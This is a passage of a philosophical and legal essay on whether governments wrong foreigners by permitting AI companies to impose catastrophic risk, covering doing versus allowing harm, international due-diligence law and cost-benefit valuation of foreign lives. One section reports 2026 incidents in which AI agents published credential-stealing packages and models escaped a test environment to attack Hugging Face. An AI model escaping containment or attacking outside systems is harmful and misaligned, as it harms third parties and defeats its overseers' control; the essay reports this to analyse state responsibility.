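A surgeon who is right about the odds still needs the patient's consent. Häggström makes this point in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, who he complains "says not a word about consent". He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess. But if he is right, a government that took that risk on their behalf would be overruling their judgement about their own lives.

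Consent cannot mean that everyone has a veto, though. Hansson observes that if each person could forbid every risk, neighbours would stop each other from driving or heating their houses, and nobody could do anything. Asking what people would agree to under ideal conditions does not help much either, because reasonable people follow different rules about risk. Häggström accepts that requiring every individual's consent to building superintelligence would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds it.

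No existing institution could hold such a vote, and even if one could, a majority might impose the danger on a minority that gains nothing. He at least recognises that the people at risk should have some part in the decision.

It is sometimes permissible to expose people to a risk without their consent if they also benefit. Doctors operate on unconscious patients who need urgent surgery, and people put up with traffic they never agreed to. But a doctor who could wake the patient would have to ask first. Drivers face much the same risks as they impose, and an injured pedestrian can claim damages. A government that endangers the whole world has time to consult others, and it cannot compensate them after a catastrophe. Like a surgeon paid for each operation, it also has an incentive to overestimate the benefit to outsiders, because its own people stand to profit.

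Under Hansson's rule, the state might not need each outsider's consent if it made the technology as safe as it reasonably could and ensured that outsiders received a fair share of the benefits. Promising that the benefits will eventually spread would not be enough.

A government also cannot use this reply to defend a discount on foreign lives. If it justifies the risk by the lives that new medicines will save in Kenya, it must give equal weight to the deaths that the technology may cause there. Similarly, a surgeon who described the years a patient might gain, but reported only a tenth of the true risk of dying during surgery, would not have shown that the operation was in the patient's interest.

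## Whether permitting private developers counts as imposing risk

In the running example, private companies build the technology and the government only permits them to. According to Premise 3, the government is still responsible for the risk, and a statist can best resist the argument by denying this. If the companies are third parties in Miller's sense, the government protects people by regulating them, and it may favour its own people when it does so.

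### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish three ways of being involved in a harm. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, sets out their examples, in which a cart injures Bill, who is sitting at the bottom of a hill:

- Doing harm: Sue pushes the cart, and it rolls down the hill into Bill.
- Allowing harm: the cart is already rolling. Sue could put a rock in its way but doesn't.
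- Enabling harm: the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. Sue takes the rock away.

According to Barry and Øverland, when someone does harm, an unbroken causal process connects their action to the injury. Someone who enables harm also acts, but no such process connects the action to the injury. Sue, for example, removes the rock but never touches the cart. Barry and Øverland think that people must make greater sacrifices to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and greater sacrifices still to avoid doing it. They also report that people disagree about how to classify what Sue does. People are more inclined to say that she does harm if she knows Bill will be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone.

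Philippa Foot, the British philosopher whose work began much of this debate, distinguished doing harm from allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought people do harm when they start a harmful sequence of events or keep one going that would otherwise have stopped, and allow harm when they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to step in.

Warren Quinn thought that people can kill without acting. Suppose a passenger sees someone tied to the track ahead and could stop the train, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn held that the passenger kills, because he is using the train's motion for his own purpose. If he had some other reason for leaving it running, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, he would only have let the person die.

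Woollard thinks it matters who owns the obstacle. In her example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and Victor's own car is blocking its path. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard thinks Bob does harm, although he has only removed an obstacle, because Victor's own property was protecting him. If Bob had moved his own car, she thinks he would have allowed the harm.

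### Whether a government can merely allow anything

The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that a government cannot excuse itself by saying that it only failed to act. They thought that if each execution deterred some eighteen murders, as one disputed study suggested, a state without the death penalty would be answerable for the murders it failed to deter. They meant the argument to cover regulation too.

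A private person can stay out of other people's affairs, but a government must have some policy on what people may do to each other. If a homeowner sues a factory over air pollution and loses, the court has given the factory a right to pollute. Sunstein and Vermeule imagine an absolute monarch who has written all the laws on homicide, yet claims a private person's freedom not to get involved when her subjects kill one another. They find her claim absurd because her laws already influence how many people die.

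They add that the usual reasons for judging omissions less harshly don't apply to officials. A rule that forced private people to help each other would restrict their liberty, but officials lose no liberty when citizens ask them to prevent deaths at work.

Lee (2011) objects in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* that this proves too much. Congress repealed the federal speed limits in 1995, and a later study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next decade to the repeal. If choosing a policy is the same as causing whatever follows from it, Congress killed those people. Sunstein and Vermeule can answer that the benefits of faster travel also count, since they accept that rejecting the distinction only begins the analysis. But it still seems wrong to say that Congress killed 12,545 people.

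*Doing, Allowing, and the State*, a philosophical reply to Sunstein and Vermeule, argues that although a government always has some policy, and more people may die under one policy than under another, this does not show that the government killed them. It compares the government to a driver who is hurrying to save five people from drowning, but can reach them in time only by running over someone who has fallen in the road. If he stops, the five drown. They would have lived had he driven on, but he has not killed them.

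The legal scholar Steiker (2005) makes a narrower reply in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*. She accepts that governments are a special kind of moral agent, but objects to carrying that idea over from civil regulation to criminal punishment. An execution is a purposeful killing, whereas a government that fails to deter a murder is at most reckless about it or knows that it will happen. She compares such a government to a mother who fails to protect her child from a boyfriend who murders the child. The mother had a duty to act, and her blame depends on what she knew and wanted, but her failure is not the same as intentional murder.

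Steiker's reply does not undermine Sunstein and Vermeule's premise as it applies to AI, because safety rules for companies are civil regulation. But her example of the mother gives less support to foreigners' claims. The mother is to blame because she already owed her child protection, and a statist denies that a state owes foreigners the same.

Sunstein and Vermeule make two arguments, and only the first clearly applies to foreign victims. The first is that a law permitting a factory to pollute settles what the factory may do to everyone downwind, including people across the border. The second is that a government is to blame for omissions because it has a duty to protect people, but that duty may cover only its own population. Lee thinks the difference between doing and allowing harm matters most between strangers, and matters less when one party has a duty to protect the other. A statist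 could conclude that the difference matters more when the person at risk is a farmer in Kenya than when that person is a citizen.

Outsiders also have a reason not to want Sunstein and Vermeule's argument to succeed completely. If killing people were no worse for a government than failing to save them, the constraint on killing would disappear, and the government could approve the factory near the border because its medicine saves more people than its fumes kill. The argument from the duty not to kill therefore works only if killing is worse than failing to save for governments too, and if governments that support dangerous companies do more than allow harm.

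### How far a state can be involved

A state can be involved in a company's dangerous work in many ways, from not noticing it to running it.

| What the state does | Does it help cause the risk? | Can it control the risk? | Does it know of the risk? | Does it profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to notice the work | No | Not until it finds out | No, though perhaps it should | Through ordinary taxes |
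| Tolerates it | Only by leaving it alone | Yes, by passing a law | Yes | Through ordinary taxes |
| Licenses it | Yes, if the work needs a licence | Yes, through conditions | Yes, if it has examined the work | Through taxes and fees |
| Buys from or subsidises the company | Yes, if the money makes the work bigger or faster | Partly, through the contract | Usually | Yes, if it uses the product |
| Shields the company from liability or stricter local law | Yes, by removing a reason for care | Yes, by keeping the local law | Usually | Through taxes and investment |
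| Promotes its exports | Yes, by spreading the product | Less once the product is abroad | Usually | Through trade and influence |
| Directs the work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A state that has not noticed the danger is at most allowing it, and is to blame only if it should have looked for it. Once someone has warned the state, it is tolerating the danger.

On most accounts, tolerating private development still counts as allowing rather than doing, but Quinn's train case suggests that the state's reason matters. One government might leave the companies alone because it thinks people should be free to do research, and would not mind if a court or another country stopped them. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* argues that not forbidding something is different from authorising it, especially when a government holds back out of respect for people's rights. Another government might leave the companies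 alone because it wants what they are building, like Quinn's passenger, who lets the train run because it is taking him where he wants to go. That government might object if anyone else stopped them.

A licence goes further, at least where the work would otherwise be illegal. The government has considered the danger and lifted its own ban, so it cannot say it had no part in the decision. Barry and Øverland would call this enabling, because the government removes an obstacle, but Foot would still call it allowing. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its advanced AI chips, the H200, to approved customers in China, and that the United States would take a quarter of the proceeds, which would give the government a direct interest in approving sales.

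**Buying and subsidising.** In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four developers of frontier AI: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A customer isn't responsible for everything its supplier does, but on Foot's account it does harm if its money sustains a dangerous project that would otherwise have stopped. These contracts probably did not do that, because the companies had far more money from other sources, but a grant that paid for most of a project would.

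**Shielding from stricter law.** In December 2025 President Trump signed an order called Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked for a proposed federal law to override conflicting state laws. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so the effect depends on the courts, Congress and whether states give in.

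Many state AI laws have nothing to do with catastrophes. But suppose California required developers to guard against a worldwide disaster, and the task force had that law struck down. The federal government would then have taken away the rock, and philosophers would describe this differently:

- Barry and Øverland would say that it enabled any harm that followed.
- McMahan would probably say that it did harm, like the stranger who pulls the boy away from the dyke.
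- Woollard would ask whose protection it was. Californians could say that the law was theirs, but the farmer in Kenya only happened to benefit from it. She would have a stronger complaint if Washington threatened Kenya with tariffs until it dropped a safety law of its own.

The administration can reply that it wants one national standard instead of fifty different ones. This is a good answer if the national standard protects people at least as well, just as someone who replaces one rock with another has not endangered Bill. But the order asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, which leaves open how much protection it would provide. And a government that goes to court to prevent others from restraining the companies can no longer say that it wouldn't mind if someone else prevented the harm.

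A July 2025 order, Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose packages for sale abroad. Each package includes chips, data storage, AI models, security measures and applications. Packages the government selects can get federal help such as loans and loan guarantees.

Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its people. He thinks the seller contributes to the harm, and that knowingly giving others the means to do harm is an especially bad way of enabling it. AI exports are less clear-cut. Most buyers will use them harmlessly, the order requires exporters to obey American export controls, and people abroad gain from the products. But if a model could cause a catastrophe, a government that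 had helped pay for its spread could not call itself a bystander. The people at risk would also include many whose countries never bought the model.

**Directing the work.** In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The order told the Energy Department to build a platform that combines federal supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, train new models for science, and work with companies that have advanced AI. The government chooses the programme's goals and supplies much of its equipment. If a catastrophe began in this programme, the government would have done more than allow it. But the programme is for scientific research, so it does not make the government the developer of every model that the same companies build for sale.

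A government does more than merely allow dangerous work when it acts to make that work bigger, faster, or harder for others to restrain. By that standard, the United States has done more than allow its AI industry to grow. It would also struggle to claim ignorance, given the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. None of this shows how much each measure added to the risk of catastrophe. The military contracts may have added almost nothing, and security requirements for exports could even reduce the danger.

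Barry's examples count against the defence that a government's help makes no difference because a rival country would build the same technology anyway. If ten people push a boulder onto someone when five would have been enough, each of them contributes to the death, although none of them made the difference. Likewise, if Jill shoots Bob, she harms him even if Andy would have shot him a moment later. The presence of a rival does not turn a contribution into a mere failure to prevent harm, but it may affect whether the government's policy is justified, for instance if the rival would be much more careless.

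### What a state does in its citizens' name

Nagel's own argument for equality makes it hard for a statist to treat the companies as mere third parties. Most of the inequalities he thinks a state must justify to its citizens arise through private dealings. One citizen sells software, another cleans offices, and the first ends up much richer. No official decided this, but the state enforced the contracts and protected the property, so on Nagel's view it has to justify the result.

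The companies in the running example depend on the same laws. The state protects their laboratories and patents and makes their customers pay what they owe. Under its company law, investors can usually lose only the money they put in, however much damage the company does. If enforcing these rules makes the state answerable for the wealth the companies create at home, it is hard to see why the state would not also be answerable for the danger they create abroad.

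A statist's first reply is that a state enforces people's ownership of kitchen knives without being responsible for stabbings. That is true, but the state forbids stabbings. It also forbids swindling, so it is not responsible for the resulting inequality in the same way as it is for inequality that arises from lawful trade. The argument therefore covers only dangers that the law permits, including the one in the running example.

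The other reply is that the state answers only to its citizens, because it makes laws in their name, not Kenyans'. But what a state has done is a separate question from whom it owes an explanation. Nagel limits the demand for equal shares to citizens, but he does not limit the right not to be killed in this way. If the state is responsible for what it permits, it has to answer to anyone whose rights are violated as a result.

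A libertarian can avoid this argument more easily. Nozick thought that people have property rights before any state exists, so a state that protects those rights is only respecting what people already own. On that view, the state is not responsible for the inequalities of a free market, and perhaps not for the market's dangers either. But a libertarian who says this can hardly defend subsidies or federal loan guarantees, which have no place in a state that only protects people's rights.

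*Doing, Allowing, and the State* rejects another argument a government might make, that its duty to serve its own people allows it to support the companies even at some danger to foreigners. If you promise someone your iPod in exchange for theatre tickets, you owe it to them, but you would not owe them a stranger's iPod even if you had promised it, because it was never yours to give. People's bodies belong to them even more clearly than their possessions do, so a government cannot gain a right to harm foreigners by taking on duties to its citizens.

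### If only the developers are responsible

The best case for the opposite view starts from a state that merely tolerates the companies. It has given them no money, overridden no stricter law and promoted no exports. The engineers and executives freely chose to build the technology. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* argues that an accomplice must do something more specific than affect what other people do, such as encourage the wrongdoer or deliberately supply the means. Sudan's government supplied the means when it armed the Janjaweed militia for its raids in Darfur.

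On this view, a law that restrains the companies to protect Kenyans is a form of aid. Such a law may be generous and wise, but the state owes it to outsiders only if it has a duty to aid them, and many statists think that duty is weak. The view also fits how we treat other freedoms. A government that lets people climb mountains or publish foolish advice is not usually to blame for the deaths that follow.

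This is a reasonable account of bare toleration, although it works better for murder than for accidents. The main reason for blaming only the murderer is that he chose to kill, whereas the developers in the running example choose only to take a risk that the government chose to permit. Blaming the developers also doesn't clear the government, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. If a man hires a killer, both are fully responsible for the murder.

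Even a state that only stands aside might seem complicit in harm, because it forbids people to use force to protect themselves except in narrow circumstances. Suppose someone is attacking you with a baseball bat and you could fend him off, but a third person ties your hands. The third person shares responsibility for your injuries. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* argues that a state is not similarly complicit when it restricts self-protection and then fails to protect someone. The restriction is fair, it argues, since each citizen is safer if the state does most of the enforcing.

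The regulating state also prevents foreigners and their governments from stopping the companies. If Kenyan agents entered the state to shut down a dangerous laboratory, its police would arrest them, and if Kenya sent soldiers, its army would fight them. But a farmer in Kenya does not get the protection that made this restriction fair to citizens, and the state claims that it would be doing her a favour if it stopped the companies itself.

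A defender can reply that Kenya benefits from the same arrangement, since other countries may not send agents or soldiers into Kenya either. This benefit may be enough to make the restriction fair for ordinary dangers, but it is less clearly enough when a company on one state's territory could kill everyone in another. International law makes the arrangement less one-sided by pairing a state's control of its territory with a duty of due diligence to keep activities there from seriously harming other states.

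## What international law asks of a state whose companies endanger foreigners

The duty of due diligence lets lawyers avoid asking whether a government that permits a danger does harm or only allows it. International law usually treats a private company's conduct as an act of the state only if the state directs the work or adopts it as its own. But the state has a separate duty to take care over what happens in its territory. If a virus escapes from a private laboratory that nobody ever inspected, the state is responsible for the lack of inspections, even though the company is responsible for the escape.

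### Fumes and mines

In the 1920s and 1930s a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. The two governments took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no country may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada therefore had to make the company control its emissions, whether the government had helped to cause them or had only tolerated them.

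The Trail Smelter arbitration is a weak guide to dangers that have yet to hurt anyone, because the fumes had already done their damage and Canada had already agreed to pay for some of it. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 is a better guide. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, never established who laid the mines. It held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Under this ruling, a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. A government could try to escape the rule by not investigating what happens on its territory.

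### A low probability of disaster

The fullest statement of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to write down and develop international law. The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, and Article 2 defines that risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

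Under the commentary, whether the articles cover a risk depends on both the probability and the size of the harm. They cover a small chance of disaster but not a very small chance of moderate harm, and there is no numerical cut-off. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone would be hard to dismiss as too slight, since the commentary expressly covers activities whose dangers rarely materialise but are grave when they do.

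A state can't excuse itself by saying that the company underestimated the danger, because the test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. The risk can change over time, as when an earthquake weakens a reservoir that used to be safe. A government therefore has to keep looking for dangerous activities on its territory, which makes it harder to benefit from not knowing about them.

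Once it finds such an activity, the articles require the state to:

- make the operator get permission, even if the work has already begun;
- base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad;
- notify the states at risk and consult them about precautions;
- inform the people at risk, including foreigners, and find out their views;
- keep monitoring the work, and withdraw permission if necessary when the operator breaks the conditions.

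When private companies do the work, the state must set suitable rules and apply them, but it does not have to run the work itself. A government that merely tolerated a dangerous project without ever requiring permission would breach international law, however sincerely it believed in the freedom to do research.

Due diligence requires a state to try to prevent harm, so an accident does not by itself prove a breach. In 1986, pollution from the Swiss chemical company Sandoz poisoned the Rhine. According to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility because it had not regulated the industry carefully enough.

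How careful a state must be depends on the hazard. The commentary illustrates this with the dispute over the *Alabama*, a warship that a private British shipyard built during the American Civil War and that destroyed many of the Union's merchant ships. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States wanted care "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". The arbitrators leaned towards the American definition, and criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were too weak. A government today could not defend itself by saying that its legislature had never passed a law on AI.

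Article 1 makes the articles hard to apply to AI because it limits them to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The articles cover a stockpile of weapons because it might explode by accident, but not because someone might decide to use the weapons in a war. An AI system that opened the valves of a foreign chemical plant would cause physical harm, though a lawyer might doubt that running software is a physical activity in the required sense. A terrorist's use of a model to design a weapon would look more like the use of stockpiled weapons in a war. A June 2001 draft by the International Law Commission explicitly excluded harm flowing from "an intervening policy decision". The final text omits those words, which leaves slightly more room for argument.

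Lawyers have already applied the duty to dangers other than pollution. In *An Ounce of Prevention*, Ortiz (2025) applies it to wildlife markets and the diseases that can spread from them, with COVID-19 as the example. Applying it to software is a bigger step, because a virus, like pollution, physically crosses borders.

The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju, the lawyer who guided the International Law Commission's work on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly only "took note" of them. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind states only where they restate customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as law. The basic duty to prevent serious harm is custom, but the status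 of some of the detailed procedures is less certain.

### The climate opinion

In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice applied the basic duty to climate change, a danger that no single state creates. It held that customary law requires every state to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the standard of care is stringent. It rejected the argument that the causes of climate change are too diffuse for the duty to apply.

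The Court said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to take appropriate action against private companies' emissions, though it did not treat those emissions as the state's own acts. Its examples included granting licences to explore for fossil fuels and paying subsidies. On this reasoning, a government cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the companies dug up the coal. A government that licensed or subsidised dangerous AI work would have similar trouble blaming the developers.

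But the Court could rely on decades of climate science that governments had approved. Nobody has comparable evidence about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The opinion supports applying the duty to worldwide risks from private industry but leaves open how strong the evidence of a risk must be.

### Weighing one state's gains against another's danger

Under the 2001 articles, a state at risk can demand talks but has no veto. If Kenya and the regulating state cannot agree on precautions, the regulating state may go ahead, provided that it still takes Kenya's interests into account. The articles tell both to look for an "equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists what they should consider, including:

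- how great the risk is, and whether anyone could prevent or repair the harm;
- the activity's advantages for the state where it takes place, compared with the potential harm abroad;
- whether the activity would still be viable after paying for prevention, and whether a safer alternative exists;
- what precautions the state at risk requires of similar activities at home.

The list gives no weights to its items. The commentary adds that prevention should not cost so much that the activity stops being economically viable. That makes sense for a paper mill that slightly pollutes a river, but for a technology that might kill everyone, it would let the companies' profits limit how much protection Kenyans could ask for. A defender of this approach could reply that the first item on the list supports stricter prevention, because nobody could repair the harm.

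Some governments worried that this balancing would weaken the duty of care. The lawyer in charge of the draft answered, in an International Law Commission report, that the balancing only defined the duty in a way both sides could accept, without weakening it. That answer is not fully convincing, because what counts as an appropriate precaution depends partly on the balance. A state with more to gain may therefore be able to justify doing less.

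Article 10 lets benefits to a state's own people be weighed against the danger to foreigners, so on this point the articles protect foreigners less than Miller or Nagel would. The articles cover harm to people, property and the environment, and have no separate rule for deaths.

### The right to life of people abroad

Human-rights law treats deaths separately and gives rights to persons, whereas the no-harm rule mainly protects states. The right to life forbids governments from killing arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from private threats. But most human-rights treaties oblige a state only towards people within its "jurisdiction", which does not obviously include a farmer in Kenya who has never dealt with the regulating state.

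Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about damage to the Caribbean marine environment. In its 2017 advisory opinion, the Court said that when an activity in one state violates the rights of people in another, those people are within the first state's jurisdiction if that state effectively controls the activity and there is a causal link between the activity and the violation. The state does not need to control the victims themselves. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that states must regulate companies on their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the right to life of people abroad.

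The European Court of Human Rights refused to go so far. In 2024 it dismissed a case that six young people from Portugal had brought against more than thirty countries over climate change, and held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them. The court worried, among other things, that the applicants' approach would bring almost everyone on earth within the jurisdiction of every large emitter. The same worry applies to a technology that endangers the whole world. But it is an awkward reason for refusing protection, because a state could then owe less to each foreigner by endangering more of them.

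The two countries with the most frontier AI companies have accepted little of this law. The United States never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights and argues that the Covenant protects only people who are both on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

The most direct legal argument for regulating AI comes from Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. It runs roughly as follows:

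1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is above zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences.
3. This is a general principle of international law, so it binds states that never agreed to an AI treaty.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats, and precaution extends that duty to threats nobody has yet proved.
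5. So states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

For the first step, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that the worry is common among researchers, but it doesn't establish how probable such a catastrophe is, and Druzin and colleagues try to make their argument without a probability.

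The third step is the most disputed. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact scope. Many environmental treaties include precaution, but some states, including the United States, call it an approach and deny that it is a binding principle. The International Law Commission records that precaution did not help Hungary when it cited ecological dangers to try to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument, partly because the peril was too vague and Hungary could have dealt with it by other means.

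The argument may not need so strong a premise. In 2011 the seabed-mining chamber of the UN's law-of-the-sea tribunal held that precaution is part of due diligence, and that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications" of a risk, even when the science is incomplete. The commentary on the 2001 articles likewise says that prevention can require action without full scientific certainty. On this version of the argument, a government already has the duty to take care, and precaution only stops it from using uncertainty as an excuse.

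Neither version determines how strict the rules should be. The best-known wording, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, refers to "cost-effective measures". A government that followed Bostrom could also argue that delaying medical advances does irreversible harm to everyone who dies in the meantime. Precaution is a stronger argument for requiring testing, monitoring and a way to stop a dangerous system than for a long ban, since these requirements are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

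Druzin and colleagues also complain that existing rules cover matters such as privacy and consumer safety but ignore extinction. That is less true now that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most capable AI models lists loss of control among the risks signatories must address.

Other lawyers want to use existing law without relying on the risk of human extinction. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, published in Just Security by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, concludes that states "arguably" have a duty of due diligence when they let companies develop AI agents on their territory. Agents are systems that can act on their own by running code or using other software. The paper also concludes that the duty extends to harm to companies and individuals abroad. Luo (2026) offers governments a practical way to carry out that duty, by overseeing access to the computing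 power that AI needs. A government that knew who was using very large amounts of computing power could intervene before harm occurred.

In September 2026, Koh and Walton responded to technology leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*). Such warnings also matter to due diligence, because a government can hardly claim it had no indication of a risk when the head of a company has said publicly that its products could be catastrophic.

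### What a government could have foreseen in June 2026

According to Just Security, states are usually responsible only for harm they could foresee, and AI agents may act unpredictably. Three incidents in 2026 suggest how much this excuse is worth. They appear in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*:

- In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.
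- In June there was a breach of an Australian government health portal, which the Institute discusses as an incident that OpenAI might have had to report.
- In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

Suppose Australia complained to the United States about the June breach. The legal test is whether this kind of harm was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted that an agent would enter that particular portal. After RubyGems, a properly informed observer would have known that agents might attack outside systems.

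American officials may not have been properly informed. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to European regulators, and the incident became public only after the Hugging Face attack. Australia's claim would probably fail under the Corfu Channel ruling, which depends on what the state knew. The claim would be stronger under the 2001 articles, because they require a state to look for such risks and make it responsible for risks it should have known about.

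Weak reporting rules are therefore part of the problem. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that escapes and hacks a foreign system will often go unreported. A government that does not require companies to report escapes will continue to find each new one unforeseeable, and the *Alabama* arbitrators would have told it to change its laws.

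Even if Australia won this argument, the breach would do little to show that a worldwide catastrophe was foreseeable. The International Law Commission requires the degree of harm to be foreseeable too, and a hacked portal is far less harmful than a disaster that kills billions. A breach that only exposed data might also fall outside the articles because it had no physical consequences. The incidents do make it foreseeable that safeguards around advanced models can fail and that the effects can reach other countries.

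### Who could enforce the duty

A state can breach some of these duties before anyone is hurt. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river on the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. This matters for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue, because Kenya, for example, could complain now if the regulating state had never assessed the danger to Kenyans.

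Kenya would struggle to find a court to hear its claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. Both can also veto any action by the UN Security Council. Kenya could respond with countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations, but these would have little effect on a great power.

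Foreigners cannot easily rely on suing the companies instead. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can probably hold the local firm liable, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is responsible too. Tran argues that no single country's system of liability and compensation would be adequate for catastrophic harm.

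A state cannot free itself from an established customary rule by announcing that it disagrees. But it can dispute what the rule requires, and with no court to decide the question, its own interpretation will often prevail. The duty can still influence what governments do, even though a political realist will call it empty. Governments obey many rules that nobody can enforce against them, and officials who want stricter regulation can cite the duty at home.

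### Whether the law permits a discount

No rule of international law sets a value for *w*. But a government that chose 0 would have trouble complying with Article 7, which requires permission for a dangerous activity to rest on an assessment of the harm it could do abroad. A regulator who relied solely on domestic-only accounting would leave that harm out.

Values between 0 and 1 are harder to judge. Under Article 15, a state may not discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury when people seek protection or redress through its courts and other procedures. A Kenyan threatened by an American company should get the same hearing as an American. But the rule covers access to procedures and does not set how heavily a regulator must count her life.

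Some states have gone further by treaty. In 1974 Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden agreed that when one of them decides whether to permit a polluting activity, it must treat a nuisance in another member country as equal to one at home. This sets *w* at 1 for the harms the treaty covers. These four friendly neighbours thought they needed a treaty, which suggests that general international law did not already clearly require equal treatment.

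Still, the law offers little support for a discount. Under the International Law Commission's standard, the care a state owes depends on the probability and size of the harm, not on the victims' nationality. A state may argue that its gains justify some danger to foreigners, but that is different from arguing that their deaths matter less. Human-rights law leaves even less room for a discount. Lawyers disagree about whether the Kenyan farmer is within the regulating state's jurisdiction. If she is, she has the same right to life as a citizen, and no court has suggested that her right could be weaker.

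Treating foreigners and citizens equally may not be enough, either. By the *Alabama* arbitrators' standard, a government that lets companies risk its own citizens' lives cannot defend itself to Kenya by saying that it treats everyone the same.

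## How cost-benefit analysis counts or omits foreign lives

International law requires a government to assess the harm its companies could do abroad, but it doesn't set a value for a foreign death. Regulators who use cost-benefit analysis can't avoid setting one, because leaving a foreign death out of the total has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

### From expected deaths to dollars

Regulators price safety with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount they assign to preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small cuts in risk. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 for a device that lowers their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. In practice, economists infer such amounts mostly from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs, or from surveys.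 The US Department of Transportation used a VSL of $13.7 million for 2024.

To judge a safety rule, a regulator goes through roughly these steps:

1. Forecast what would happen without the rule. Economists call this forecast the baseline.
2. Estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent compared with the baseline.
3. Multiply those deaths by the VSL.
4. Reduce any benefits and costs that arise in later years by a discount rate, such as 3% a year.
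5. Add the other benefits and compare the total with what the rule costs.

The regulator decides at step 2 whether to count foreign deaths, and at step 3 what price to put on a foreign life. The foreign-life weight *w* is that price divided by the domestic VSL. Leaving foreigners out at step 2 has the same effect as setting the price to zero.

In the running example, suppose that strict rules would eliminate the danger. If each life, at home or abroad, is valued at $10 million, preventing the 34,000 expected domestic deaths is worth $340 billion, and preventing the roughly 790,000 foreign deaths is worth about $7.9 trillion. Domestic-only accounting would therefore value the rules at $340 billion, while global accounting would value them at about $8.2 trillion.

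### The American rules

American agencies follow Circular A-4, a set of instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version applies today. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) quotes the circular's rule on scope, which centres the analysis on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents" of the country. If a rule will probably affect other countries too, the agency is to list those effects apart from the domestic ones.

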